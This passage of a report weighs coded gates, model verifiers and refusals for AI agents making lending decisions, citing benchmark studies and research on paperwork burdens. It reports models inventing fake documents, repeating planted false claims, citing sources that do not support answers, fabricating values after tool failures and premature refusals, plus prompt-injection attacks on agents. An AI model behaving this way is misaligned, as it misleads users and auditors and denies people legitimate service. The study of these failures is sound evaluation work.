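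The study also tested whether models produced fake documents, such as an invented eviction notice, when a user asked for them. Four models did so in 16 of 119 attempts on their own and in 4 of 119 with the harness. In a small test where the researchers planted false statements in the source documents, models repeated the planted claim in 2 of 12 attempts with the harness, compared with 1 of 12 with either type of search. Both harness failures came from a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, which in one case falsely reported that fire danger was low everywhere. After the researchers added instructions to look for signs of tampering, neither model they tested repeated a planted claim as fact. The results suggest a weakness in the harness, but 12 attempts per condition are too few to measure it. A lender faces a similar risk if its system treats whatever an applicant uploads as authoritative.

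Models also learned to fill in the citation field without necessarily supporting their answers. With the harness, 77% of responses cited a source, but a checking program found support for only about 27% of citations on average. Llama 3.1 8B cited sources most often, in 87% of its responses, but the program found support for only 7% of its citations. An auditor who checked only whether the field was filled in would greatly overestimate how well the answers were supported.

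Kereopa-Yorke is a research fellow at Flinders and a security researcher at Microsoft, which made two of the ten models. There is no sign that this affiliation favoured the company, since its two models had the smallest improvements in F1. But the researchers are evaluating a design that they want governments to specify when they buy AI.

### Gates on customer-service agents

The best evidence about gates that actually block actions comes from customer service. Several teams have used τ²-bench, a set of simulated conversations in which an agent must follow a company's written policy. *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains that the agent has some tools that only read records and others that change them. Some tasks require it to refuse the customer's request, and others require it to make the correct change. The agent succeeds only if the database ends up in the right state and the conversation meets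 a list of stated requirements.

Palumbo and colleagues, who work at two American universities, NVIDIA and Langroid, tested their FORGE system on the airline and retail tasks. They built FORGE, so they wanted it to work, but the comparison is fairer than Santander's. The benchmark's own creators wrote the tasks and the scoring. The agents also kept the full policy in their prompts in both versions, so the only difference was whether FORGE enforced the rules and told the agent why it had blocked a call. Each agent attempted each of the 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks four times:

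| Domain | Agent | Success, prompt only | Success, with FORGE | All four attempts succeed, prompt only | All four attempts succeed, with FORGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% | 86.0% | 64.0% | 72.0% |
| Airline | GPT-5.2 | 63.0% | 77.5% | 34.0% | 62.0% |
| Airline | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | 81.0% | 76.0% | 68.0% |
| Retail | Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.4% | 89.0% | 77.2% | 78.9% |
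| Retail | GPT-5.2 | 82.9% | 86.0% | 64.0% | 67.5% |
| Retail | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.5% | 87.3% | 74.6% | 77.2% |

With FORGE, the average success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% in the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% in retail. The benefit was largest for GPT-5.2, the weakest of the three agents. Gemini did slightly worse on the airline tasks with FORGE, but that could be chance because there were only 50 tasks.

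FORGE blocked something in 33 of the 150 combinations of airline task and agent. Success in those combinations rose by 31 percentage points, enough to account for the whole average gain. When an agent already follows the policy, a gate has nothing to block and only adds overhead. In this test, average running time rose by less than 7% and average cost by less than 4%.

Part of the gain came from FORGE sending the agent the reason for each block, which lets the agent correct the call or explain to the customer why the request isn't allowed. A gate that just stopped the conversation would have failed every task that required a change to the database.

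The columns for four successful attempts are especially relevant to regulated decisions, because a lender needs to give the same application the same answer every time. Without enforcement, GPT-5.2 handled only 34% of airline tasks correctly in all four attempts. Even with FORGE, no agent exceeded 72%. The remaining failures include mistakes in planning or understanding the customer, which no rule about a tool call would catch.

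*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) also argues for deterministic gates on agents that use tools, and concentrates on silent policy violations, which produce no error message. For example, a lending agent might record a loan above the cap as an ordinary approval. Task scores can miss a silent violation if the final record happens to be correct, as when an agent skips an identity check on a customer who turns out to be genuine. *LEANGUARD* (2026), another system for the same benchmark, therefore measures compliance separately from task success. Its three policies contain 45 rules in 583 lines of Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Software drafted the rules and people corrected them. Two of the final rules are stricter than the written policy, so a gate that enforces them could block something the company allows.

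### When the rules are not part of the task

Palumbo and colleagues got a very different result on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the material an agent reads. It includes banking tasks, though not loan decisions. The agent, GPT-4o, already had a simple defence that repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results. Adding FORGE reduced successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when not under attack, from 83.7% to 62.5%. A stricter set of rules, which stopped important actions once the agent had read anything untrusted, reduced that share to 33.2%.

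In the customer-service tasks, following the company's rules is part of what counts as success. If the policy forbids a refund, blocking the refund helps the agent pass. In AgentDojo, the user wants a task done and the rules exist to stop attackers, so any block that goes further than necessary lowers the score. The same gate on the same loans could likewise look good or bad depending on what the lender measures. A lender that measures compliance with its 40% cap will find the gate nearly perfect, but if it measures how many creditworthy people get loans, it may find that it's losing some of them, including people like the nurse with the new job.

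### Using a model to check the agent

A lender could also use a second model to check each action, which would let it enforce rules that depend on what someone said without reducing the conversation to a few fields. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a verifier, a language model that reads the dialogue along with the proposed tool call. If the verifier blocks the call, the system deletes the agent's turn and returns advice on what to fix. The airline test covers 24 tasks that require a refusal and 26 that require a change, so an agent that refused everything could pass at most 24 of the 50. The study compares the verifier with ToolGuard, which turns a written policy into code that checks each call. In the retail and telecom tests, GPT-5.4 was both the agent and the verifier, so both roles may misread the policy in the same way.

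*NOMOS* directly compares a fixed gate with a reconstruction of this verifier that ran on a local model. With the verifier, the agent succeeded in all five attempts on 16% of tasks, 16 percentage points below the result with the gate (confidence interval 6 to 26 points). *NOMOS* presents its own gate, so its developers had less reason to make the verifier perform well. But the paper notes that *PolicyGuard* also found the verifier got worse when a different model did the checking. A bank that won't send customers' files to an outside company may have to use a smaller local model, so this weakness could matter a lot in practice.

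Training a guard model to check tool calls may help. Shang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPolicyForge*, trained one on examples of permitted and forbidden calls. The forbidden calls all used tools that the agent was allowed to use, so the guard had to look at the details of each call. Compared with an agent that had the policy only in its prompt, the guard reduced successful attacks by 40–44% and also blocked fewer legitimate actions. If 10% of attacks had succeeded before, about 6% still would. That would be a poor result for a rule like the 40% cap, which code could enforce every time. The researchers work at Amazon Web Services, which sells tools for building agents.

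*Think Before You Act*, whose contact author works at IBM, tested JevAct, a system that combines code with a learned judge. With JevAct, all eight agents did better on telecom tasks. The share of tasks they completed in all three attempts rose by an average of 16.9 percentage points, and for Claude Opus 4.6 it rose from 39.5% to 80.7%. On airline tasks, four agents improved on this measure and two got worse.

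In telecom, the agents' main problem was giving up too early, which one of JevAct's checks is meant to prevent, so blocking forbidden actions probably had little to do with the result. The experiment didn't isolate the check against giving up, but if it explains the improvement, an outside check can help by preventing a premature refusal. A lender could use the same kind of check to stop an agent from declining the $12,000 loan before anyone has asked about overtime or offered a 60-month term.

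These experiments suggest that learned verifiers can improve on a prompt, but not that they should replace code where a rule has an exact definition.

### Blocking compared with correcting

The benefit of letting an agent try again is clearest in an experiment that separated it from the effect of blocking. *Organizational Control Layer* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulated negotiations between a seller's agent and difficult buyers, some of whom tried to extract private information or get absurdly low prices. Code enforced limits such as the seller's minimum price. With GPT-5.4-mini as the seller and no controls, 6 of 50 negotiations ended in a deal without a violation. With checks and automatic corrections, 48 did.

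They then ran the system with another model, Qwen-plus, with and without the corrections. There were no violations of the coded rules either way, but 94% of negotiations ended in a valid deal with corrections, compared with 60% without them. A correction could be as simple as replacing an offer below the minimum price with the minimum and checking the offer again. The equivalent for the $12,000 loan would be to offer the $9,030 that the cap allows. A lender that counted only the loans above the cap would rate the two designs equally.

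Shi and colleagues also tested what happens when a system writes new rules after each failure. It proposed 26 types of rule, and a language model applied them on top of the coded limits. Only three passed a test on a few hostile and harmless negotiations, and all three protected private information. The researchers then compared the options on new negotiations with Qwen-plus:

| Rules in force | Hostile negotiations with a violation | Harmless negotiations with a wrongful block | Negotiations that ended in a deal |
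|---|---|---|---|
| Coded limits only | 57.0% | 0% | 99.4% |
| Coded limits and all 26 rules | 28.9% | 13.3% | 77.8% |
| Coded limits and the three tested rules | 31.1% | 0% | 83.9% |

The 23 rules that failed the test prevented few additional violations and caused all the wrongful blocks. The seller was better off without some of the lost deals, because they involved violations. The violation rates are also artificially high, since the researchers prompted the seller in a way that made it easy to exploit, and a language model judged what counted as a violation. Still, the comparison is a warning to a bank that adds a rule after every bad loan without checking what else the rule blocks.

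### What a test at a lender would involve

None of the field experiments described earlier randomly assigned applications to the same language-model agent with or without a gate, and Voboril's prototype at Erste Bank blocked nothing.

A lender could build on the experiment that Jansen and colleagues analysed at a car lender by randomly assigning each application to an agent with the policy in its prompt, the same agent with gates, or a program that runs only the gates and sends everything else to a person. The last group would supply the comparison missing from the Santander study. To avoid making forbidden loans, the lender could have a person decide the applications assigned to the agent without gates and only record what the agent would have approved.

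Counting loans above the cap would be almost pointless, because a working gate with correct records prevents all of them. The lender would learn more from default rates, complaints, and an independent review of blocked cases by people who didn't know which system had handled them. To find out whether rejected applicants would have repaid, it would also have to approve a random sample of the loans the gate blocked. It could consider this only for limits it had chosen itself, not those set by law.

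Such a test would need many loans. A standard approximation for the number in each group is

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

where p is the average default rate and d is the difference the lender wants to detect. This gives the test an 80% chance of finding the difference if it exists. To distinguish a default rate of 10% from one of 9%, the lender would need about 14,000 loans in each group, and then it would have to wait a year or more for enough of them to succeed or fail. The car lender's experiment produced about 140,000 loans, so a large lender could do this.

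## What refusals cost, who pays and when

A lender that turns its 40% cap into a gate pays for the gate long before it prevents a bad loan. Someone has to decide what counts as monthly income, including for people like the roofer. Programmers have to write and test the code, connect it to payroll and credit records, and make sure staff and other systems can't bypass it. The lender also needs staff to handle the cases the gate blocks. The benefit is the errors the gate prevents, which don't appear in the lender's accounts.

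### Rules cost more to write and less to apply

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, analysed the same trade-off in law. Lawmakers decide what a rule, such as a 40% cap, requires before anyone acts, whereas a judge decides what a standard, such as "reasonable ability to repay", requires when applying it to what someone has already done. Rules therefore usually take more work to create, but standards take more work to interpret and apply. Rules are better suited to frequent decisions because lawmakers do the work once instead of leaving it to be repeated in every case. A lender that makes 10,000 similar personal loans a year has a good reason to write a detailed rule, but one that finances two unusual business takeovers a year probably doesn't.

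Kaplow distinguishes when a command gets its content from how detailed it is. A cap with different income definitions for salaried, seasonal and newly hired applicants is still a rule. A lender can therefore reduce false refusals by writing a more detailed rule, which is worthwhile until the extra detail costs more than the mistakes it prevents.

People can also find out more easily how a rule applies to them, and adjust. An applicant who knows the cap can ask for $9,030 instead of $12,000. The lender loses this advantage if it keeps the cap secret.

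Language models weaken the cost argument for rules. In 1992, applying a standard meant paying a person to think about each case. A model can now read a loan file and assess ability to repay for much less than a loan officer would cost. The arguments about authority and auditing don't depend on this cost.

### When a gate pays for itself

Suppose a gate costs $400,000 to build and adds $2 of checking to each application. It wrongly refuses 1% of applications, and each false refusal costs the lender $150. Without the gate, 0.4% of applications would lead to an error that costs $2,500 to correct later. If the gate stops all of these errors, then

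```
saving per application = 0.4% × $2,500 − $2 − 1% × $150
                       = $10 − $2 − $1.50
                       = $6.50

applications to break even = $400,000 ÷ $6.50 ≈ 61,500
```

These figures are invented, and the result is sensitive to them:

| Assumption changed | Saving per application | Applications to break even |
|---|---|---|
| None | $6.50 | 61,500 |
| Gate stops only half of the errors | $1.50 | 266,700 |
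| 4% false refusals | $2.00 | 200,000 |
| 6% false refusals | −$1.00 | Never |

Above a false refusal rate of about 5.3%, the gate loses money on every application, so higher volume increases the loss. The false refusal rate is also the hardest number to measure. It can't safely be assumed to be zero, since even the gate in *NOMOS* refused some legitimate tasks.

With 10,000 applications a month, the lender would break even in about six months. With 1,000 a month, it would need more than five years, and it might well change its lending policy before then.

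Both estimates assume that errors cost money immediately. Suppose instead that each error surfaces a year after the application. In its first year, the larger lender spends $400,000 on building the gate and $420,000 on checks and false refusals, but avoids no bills. It is $820,000 behind after 12 months and breaks even only after about two years, so a manager who reviews the project at the end of the first year will see costs and no savings.

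### A gate compared with a model that checks every action

A lender could avoid much of the construction cost by having a language model check each action against the written policy, but it would then pay for the model on every application. In a HousingWire column on mortgage AI, Sandeep Shivam recalls that a single large language model looked good in a pilot but "broke at production volume due to cost and latency". Its replacement combined several types of model. The column gives no price per check, so this comparison also uses invented figures.

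Suppose the model costs $50,000 to set up, needs the same $2 of verified data per application as the gate, and adds 10 cents of computing per application. If the two are equally accurate, the gate costs $350,000 more to set up and saves 10 cents per application. A lender would have to process 3.5 million applications to recover the difference, so few would build a gate just to save on computing.

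Differences in accuracy matter much more. If the model misses one error in ten, it costs $1 more per application, and the gate breaks even after about 318,000 applications. But if the model also makes no false refusals, it avoids the $1.50 per application that the gate's false refusals cost, and the gate never breaks even. A lender should therefore measure both kinds of error before it compares computing bills. It also has to budget for rewriting a gate's rules when the policy changes, or for retesting a hosted model whenever the supplier updates it.

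### What applicants pay

The break-even calculation leaves out the cost to applicants. Suppose the gate makes every applicant find and upload a payslip, which takes 20 minutes. If their time is worth $20 an hour, each applicant loses $6.67, slightly more than the $6.50 the lender saves. The lender would still profit from the gate, but it and its applicants together would be worse off.

Some applicants give up when they are asked for paperwork. The Center for Advanced Hindsight's *Using Deadlines and Just-In-Time Information to Help Small Business Owners* describes Accion, a small-business lender that asked applicants for documents such as bank statements and business plans. About 26% of applicants who had completed an initial application withdrew at this stage, before an underwriter looked at their case. Some may have found money elsewhere or realised that they wouldn't qualify, but applicants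 and loan officers both described collecting the documents as the hardest part.

The lender also loses money when wrongly refused applicants go elsewhere. If a fifth of them did, and the lender lost the $900 margin on each, a false refusal would cost $330 instead of $150. The gate would then need about 85,000 applications to break even.

Tang's *The Value of Privacy* used a randomised experiment on a Chinese online lending platform to measure how individual questions affected whether people finished their applications. About 270,000 people started an application, and the platform removed one or more questions for most of them. On average, 31% finished. Removing a request for the applicant's social network ID raised that rate by 3.4% (about one percentage point), and removing a request for an employer's phone number raised it by 2%. Removing a question about marital status made no difference.

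People who completed the longer form were no less risky, so the extra questions hadn't kept out bad borrowers. Tang attributes the lost applications mainly to privacy, not effort. The employer question put off only people who had a job, although the unemployed would have had more trouble finding a former employer's number. Tang estimates that the two questions together reduced borrowers' welfare by 13% and the platform's expected revenue from $4.88 to $4.40 per applicant. A question that does predict default, such as one about verified income, could be worth this loss. The platform learned of the loss only because it ran an experiment, since people who close a web page rarely explain why.

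### Who drops out

Public benefits provide better evidence about paperwork, because agencies record why each application failed. SNAP, the main US food aid programme, requires an application, supporting documents and an interview with a caseworker. Los Angeles County traditionally scheduled the interview without asking when the applicant was free. It turned down anyone who hadn't completed one within 30 days, even if they otherwise qualified. Homonoff (2024), in *SNAP Eligibility Enforcement and Program Adoption*, gives the outcomes for 2018–2019:

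| Outcome | Share of applications |
|---|---|
| Approved | 43.5% |
| Declined for a missed interview | 33.7% |
| Declined for missing proof of income | 8.3% |
| Declined as ineligible | 6.5% |
| Declined for other reasons | 8.0% |

Some people who missed the interview were ineligible, so the table doesn't show how many of these declines were mistakes. But the county was declining cases with incomplete checks instead of deferring them.

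*Administrative Burden and Procedural Denials* (Giannella, Homonoff and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 65,000 applicants for food aid in Los Angeles, some of whom could call for an interview whenever it suited them. By the fifth day, the county had approved 27% of this group and 14% of the others. The gap was about six percentage points by day 30 and later narrowed to a little over two as people reapplied. Rigid interview scheduling therefore delayed aid for most of those affected and kept a smaller number from getting it for at least several months.

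The harm can last for years. In *The Financial Consequences of Being Denied Benefit Access*, Homonoff, Lee and Meckel (2025) linked SNAP records to credit reports. They estimated that people who got SNAP only because of the flexible interviews owed $236 less on credit cards in the first year, $1,394 less in the second and $2,436 less in the third. In San Francisco, people who lost benefits because the county had assigned them a late interview date had credit scores about 15 points lower the following year. The counties' own records would not show these debts or credit scores, but lenders could count them against the same people when they apply for a loan.

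Nichols and Zeckhauser defended such hurdles in 1982, arguing that tedious applications put off people who could earn more by spending the time at work, which leaves more help for those who need it. Evidence from disability benefits suggests the opposite. Deshpande and Li found in *Who Is Screened Out?* (2019) that after the US Social Security Administration closed offices that helped people apply, applications in the surrounding areas fell by 10% but the number of recipients fell by 16%. If the missing applicants had been typical, both numbers would have fallen by about the same proportion. The closures therefore seem to have hurt eligible people the most, and the effect was largest for those with little education and moderately severe conditions. Deshpande and Li also show that the 1982 model gives the opposite result if an application is hard to understand rather than just slow.

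Whom a check screens out also depends on whether it applies to new applicants or existing recipients. Indiana outsourced welfare processing in two-thirds of its counties to IBM, which replaced local caseworkers with websites and call centres. According to Wu, in *Welfare Cuts and Well-Being*, the new system had zero tolerance for errors, made people resubmit all their eligibility documents and kept callers waiting a long time. Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, found that a year later enrolment had fallen by 15% in SNAP, 24% in cash assistance and 4% in Medicaid, which provides health coverage. The system screened out less needy people among new applicants, as the 1982 argument predicts, but needier people among those already receiving benefits. Wu and Meyer also report that the loss of Medicaid enrolment largely persisted after the state abandoned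 the system.

Mortgage borrowers have had similar problems. Until September 2009, people with loans insured by the US Federal Housing Administration (FHA) could refinance without documenting their employment. The FHA then began requiring proof of employment and income, excluded the unemployed, and made borrowers who owed more than their home was worth pay closing costs upfront. *No Job, No Money, No Refi* (DeFusco and Mondragon, 2020) found that refinancing fell sharply, particularly among people who were likely to be unemployed or who faced the new costs. Kellogg Insight's *Not Everyone Benefited from Lower Interest Rates During the Great Recession* (2019) puts the overall reduction at 50%.

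The FHA wanted fewer defaults. Refusing a new loan prevents a default on that loan, but the FHA already insured these borrowers' existing loans. If it stopped someone from refinancing at a lower rate, it still insured the same person, whose monthly payment was higher than it would have been after refinancing. The refusal could therefore increase the risk it was supposed to reduce. Other borrowers may even gain from these refusals. The Roosevelt Institute's *Unlocking the Significant Potential of Mortgage Refinancing for Working Families* argues that low-income borrowers who don't refinance effectively subsidise the lower rates of high-income borrowers who do.

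### Delays that serve a purpose

A delay can itself be useful. US law gives people three business days to cancel many loans secured on a home they already own. The wait helps a borrower who has second thoughts on the second day, although everyone else gets their money later. Requiring staff to confirm a payment before it leaves the bank works in a similar way. Such confirmation makes most sense for steps that are hard to reverse, such as paying out the $12,000.

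AI may make deliberate friction more valuable. See Clearly's *Discipline Is Refusal*, by a software developer, argues that slow manual work used to make people careful by accident. AI removes that slowness, so the developer adds hard stops, including a release script that won't run if tests fail or the documentation doesn't match the code. Similarly, a loan officer who spends an hour on a file has time to notice that something is odd. An agent that records the approval in seconds removes that opportunity unless the lender adds a check. lerugray's *Boolean Gates* accepts that rigid checks will block some useful work, and considers them worthwhile anyway because a check that gives way when the bot pushes back doesn't do its job.

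This defence works only if the check tests for the actual harm. *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a gate that required coding agents to attach a permit and proof of passing tests to each change. The agents complied, but none of the tests checked whether the web page loaded without crashing. When it did crash, the gate delayed the urgent repair. A lender could make the same mistake by requiring a completed affordability form without checking the income on it, then making a borrower in difficulty fill in the form again before reducing their payments.

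### Why lenders loosen gates

The people who lose business because of a gate are often not the people who deal with bad loans. In the break-even example, a manager who switches the gate off saves $35,000 a month immediately and causes $100,000 a month in corrections that start a year later. The decision looks like a saving of $420,000 over the first 12 months, and the manager may have been promoted before the corrections start.

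Staff can also bypass a gate without switching it off. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied 242,011 consumer loan applications at a major European bank. The bank rated each applicant from 1 (best) to 24 (worst) and automatically rejected anyone rated worse than a fixed cut-off. Loan officers couldn't override a rejection, but they could change the applicant's information and request a new rating. They earned a fee for each loan made, and their pay didn't depend on whether the borrower repaid.

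In one case, an officer entered a loan application for €4,000 from someone with €23,000 of existing debts, and the system rejected it. The officer raised the applicant's monthly income from €1,900 to €1,950 and cut the debts to €10,000, and the system accepted the application. The officer then changed the debts to €19,000, got another rejection, changed them back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

In January 2009 the bank tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 because of the financial crisis, but it left the officers' sales targets unchanged. Applications that failed the first attempt had always received more attempts than those that passed, and after the change this jump in the number of attempts moved from 14 to 11. Officers who had recently made few loans made more attempts.

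Repeated attempts can be legitimate, as when a clerk finds the $12,000 applicant's overtime and resubmits the loan. But extra attempts predicted default, which suggests that the officers weren't only correcting mistakes. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of attempts was associated with a 10–15% higher default rate, after the researchers accounted for differences between loans, customers and officers. Defaults were also higher when the attempts followed each other quickly. A later version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), estimates that the incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

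An agent trained or instructed to maximise completed loans could do the same. If the gate took income and debt figures directly from payroll and credit records, the agent couldn't alter them, but an employee with permission to edit those records still could.

Paying staff by volume can make their decisions laxer even if nobody falsifies anything. *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2013) examined an experiment in which a large bank moved some small-business loan officers from a fixed salary to volume-based pay. Loan originations rose by 31%, average loan size by 15% and the likelihood of default by 28%. An audit of the written policy alone would have missed the change in lending. *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014), a later paper on the experiment, found that the bank approved many applications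 it would previously have rejected, although its credit standards hadn't changed.

Countrywide, a US mortgage lender, ran a "High Speed Swim Lane" programme that rewarded staff for volume and reportedly eliminated underwriter review for many high-risk loans, according to JD Supra. In *Memorandum Order*, the trial judge, Rakoff (2015), described loans made so quickly and with such disregard for quality assurance that poor quality was virtually certain. An appeals court later threw out the $1.27 billion penalty because the evidence didn't prove that the company intended fraud when it made its contracts (Insurance Journal, 2016). That ruling was about fraud, so it doesn't show that the lender's checks were adequate.

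### Records that would show it

The European bank's official systems kept only the last attempt on each application, so the €4,000 loan would have looked like an ordinary approval. One risk management system kept every attempt, but officers generally didn't know this, and the bank's risk managers rarely used the system.

To detect a loosened gate, a lender would need to keep:

- every attempt on an application, with what changed, who changed it and the evidence for the change;
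- every change to a rule and every exception, with the date and the person who approved it;
- the share of applications blocked each month, alongside sales targets and the mix of applicants;
- later defaults, grouped by the number of attempts and by how close the loan was to the limit.

A cluster of loans just below 40% wouldn't prove manipulation, because an honest officer might have reduced the loan to $9,030 to fit the cap. The history of attempts would show whether the officer reduced the loan or lengthened its term, or only lowered the recorded debts without explanation, which would suggest manipulation. At the European bank, defaults were more closely associated with reductions in recorded costs and debts than with increases in income and assets, which are harder to fake.

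Other records can show that a gate is too strict. Friction-Led Intelligence, a research prototype for credit decisions, flags cases where a rule rejects someone the risk model rates as safe, and near misses where the applicant has evidence the rule doesn't count. Its example is a freelance designer whose recorded disposable income is ₹3,000 below the ₹50,000 minimum for a credit card, but who has three client contracts that would raise it above the minimum if the bank counted them. The system leaves the rejection in place and sends the case to staff who can change the rule.

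Good records don't help if managers ignore them. Countrywide at times rated more than 80% of loans in the programme "high risk" in its internal quality reports, according to Midpage's (2015) summary of the 2015 order.

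## Adding refusals to a system built to accept inputs

The gate for the 40% cap defers an application if verified income is missing. This works only if the lender's software leaves a missing figure blank. A system built to decide every application may fill in the figure, force a yes or no, and start the next step without waiting.

### A loan system that always finishes

Suppose a lender's system works like this:

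1. The application form fills blanks with defaults. If the payroll service doesn't return an income, the form enters $6,000 a month, the average for past borrowers.
2. The credit model returns either "approve" or "decline".
3. Each night, a program pays out the approved loans and sends everyone else a letter declining the application.

The applicant for the $12,000 loan earns $5,000 a month, but the payroll service times out and the form is filled in with $6,000, so the debt ratio comes out at 35% instead of 42%. The model approves the loan, and the lender sends the money that night.

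The lender now adds the 40% gate between the second and third steps. The gate also computes 35% and allows the loan. Its test for missing income never triggers, because the field contains a number. Someone who really earns $6,000 would have an identical record, so no test of that field could distinguish the two applicants. The default can also cause a false refusal. An applicant who earns $9,000 and pays $2,100 on other debts has a true ratio of 28%, but with the default income the gate computes 42% and blocks the loan.

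The gate then can't record that it blocked the case, because the decision field accepts only "approve" or "decline". If the gate leaves "approve" there, the nightly program pays out the loan. If it writes "decline", the lender rejects an applicant because of an income it made up. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026), a fairness audit of language models as mortgage underwriters, similarly requires its model to approve or deny each application. It offers "unverifiable information" and "incomplete application" only as reasons for denial, so a model that keeps to this format can't request the missing document.

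The gate could leave the decision field empty, but the nightly program wasn't designed to handle empty fields. It might crash at the first one and delay every loan after it, or treat anything other than "approve" as a decline. *$\lambda_A$* (2026), which defines a formal language for connecting language models and tools, proves that a correctly typed program in that language can get stuck only at a failed guard (a condition that an output must meet). The proof assumes that tools always return a result, and the payroll service doesn't always do so. Even so, it shows why a lender that adds a guard also has to specify what happens when the guard fails.

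### Missing data that looks normal

Language models have similar trouble with missing data. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 688 requests for values, such as an account balance, that its tool then failed to supply. The model never misled the user when the tool reported an error, but it did so 45.3% of the time when the tool reported success but returned "[REDACTED]" in place of the value. In those cases, it either stated a value it didn't have or invented a reason for withholding it.

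Across all types of failure, the rate was 14.1%. It fell to 0.87% when the prompt required the model to write a line saying whether retrieval had succeeded or failed before it answered. Telling the model to check the result, without giving it a failure state to report, reduced the rate only to 6.5%. The model is old, and a larger model from the same family judged the answers, so the exact rates may not carry over to newer agents. But the comparison suggests that a system handles missing data better when it has an explicit way to record that the data is missing.

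Incomplete data is harder to catch than a blank field. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026), four agents received either part of the data they had asked for or an explicit denial at the same point in a task. They gave a wrong or unsupported answer in 35.2% of runs with partial data and 16% of runs with a denial. One agent added up half the rows in a file and reported revenue of $32,000, when the correct total was $48,750. A credit report that listed only half of an applicant's debts would mislead a gate in the same way.

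In a separate test, Kaynar and colleagues told the agents never to invent a value. This reduced fabrication overall but didn't help with partial data, because the agents hadn't detected that anything was missing. This problem is better fixed in the tool that fetches the data, which could compare the number of accounts it received with the number the credit bureau says it sent, and return an error if they differ.

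*AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents refrain from acting when they should, counts it as a failure if an agent fills in a critical missing detail with a default and doesn't tell the user before acting. The lender's form would fail this test whenever the payroll service timed out.

### Turning a written policy into gates

*NOMOS* tries to add refusals to an agent's existing tools without changing the tools. It compiles a written policy into gates in four steps:

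1. A program splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model proposes rules for each clause. It does this five times and can use only conditions from a fixed list.
3. A program checks whether each proposed rule can work with the available tools. It repairs or rejects the ones that can't, then keeps the rules that a majority of the five runs produced.
4. A program writes out the remaining rules, each with the sentence it came from.

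The developers tried this on the airline and retail policies from τ²-bench. The third step repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed airline rules and 13% of the retail rules because of structural defects. The last column gives a possible equivalent at a lender:

| Defect | Airline (79 proposals) | Retail (53 proposals) | Lending equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 | Nothing may happen before an identity check, including the identity check |
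| The rule demands confirmation for a lookup | 5 | 0 | The applicant must say yes each time the agent reads the file |
| The rule needs a value the tool doesn't take | 8 | 1 | A loan-amount limit applies to the tool that changes an address |
| No available tool can satisfy the rule | 5 | 0 | An online lender requires a visit to a branch |
| The rule covers every tool and can't be narrowed | 11 | 2 | A condition meant for approvals applies to everything |

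The first defect came from a retail clause that required the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that authenticate customers. Under this rule, the agent could never have authenticated a retail customer or used any other tool. The program repaired the rule by exempting those two tools.

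After removing duplicates and proposals with too few votes, the compiler kept 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules. The developers also ran the compiler on a separate set of proposals with all the checks switched off. It produced 14 airline rules, 8 of which couldn't function, and 5 retail rules, 3 of which couldn't function. A much stronger language model made some of the same mistakes, including a rule that would have blocked every airline tool.

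The checks test each rule separately, so two rules that pass can still block each other. For example, a lender might have one rule that requires consent to be recorded before an identity check, and another that requires an identity check before consent is recorded.

A rule can also work exactly as written and still be wrong. In a telecom test during development, the policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The compiler produced a rule that blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one. The rule passed the structural checks. The developers then replayed it on recorded conversations and found that it would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful tasks. The rule also applied the same condition to a tool that restores suspended phone lines, where it would have refused none of 44 calls.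 Deleting the whole rule would therefore have removed a useful protection along with the faulty one.

### What the compiled gates prevented and what they cost

The developers compared the same agent, a fairly small open-weight model, with and without the gates:

| | Airline, no gates | Airline, gates | Retail, no gates | Retail, gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to records that violated policy | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
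| Same, if one "yes" can cover several changes | 36.8% | 2.6% | 13.6% | 5.3% |
| Changes per conversation | 1.41 | 0.46 | 1.34 | 1.28 |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Tasks completed with no violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

Violations fell sharply in both domains. In the airline test, the agent made only a third as many changes but didn't complete fewer tasks, so the gates mostly removed changes it shouldn't have made. The differences in overall task completion could be due to chance.

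The developers measured violations with hand-written rules instead of the compiled ones. This was a better check than the Santander study's answer key, whose thresholds were close to those of the gates being tested, but the two sets of rules still shared a mistake. The airline policy prohibits changes to basic economy flights but lets those passengers upgrade their cabin. Both sets blocked the upgrades, so the comparison counted some legitimate upgrades as violations. The developers found the mistake only when they had another model read the full policy and then checked the disputed cases. The effect on the results was small, but a lender that tests its gate against its own reading of a policy could make a similar mistake without noticing.

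The compiler can also fail to produce a rule for a clause. In retail, two such clauses accounted for 21 of the 40 remaining violations.

The gates made some legitimate work harder. In AgentDojo's simulated banking assistant, task success without any attack fell from 79.2% to 70.8%. With only 16 tasks, the confidence interval runs from a loss of 20.8 points to a gain of 2.1, so the true loss could be large or zero. The gates twice blocked payment of a genuine bill because the account number appeared only in the bill, and the rule allowed payments only to recipients the user had named or paid before. On a workplace messaging test, where agents constantly act on what they read, a similar rule cut success from 90.5% to 14.3%. A lending agent that pays off an applicant's old debts would have the same problem because it would take the account numbers from statements.

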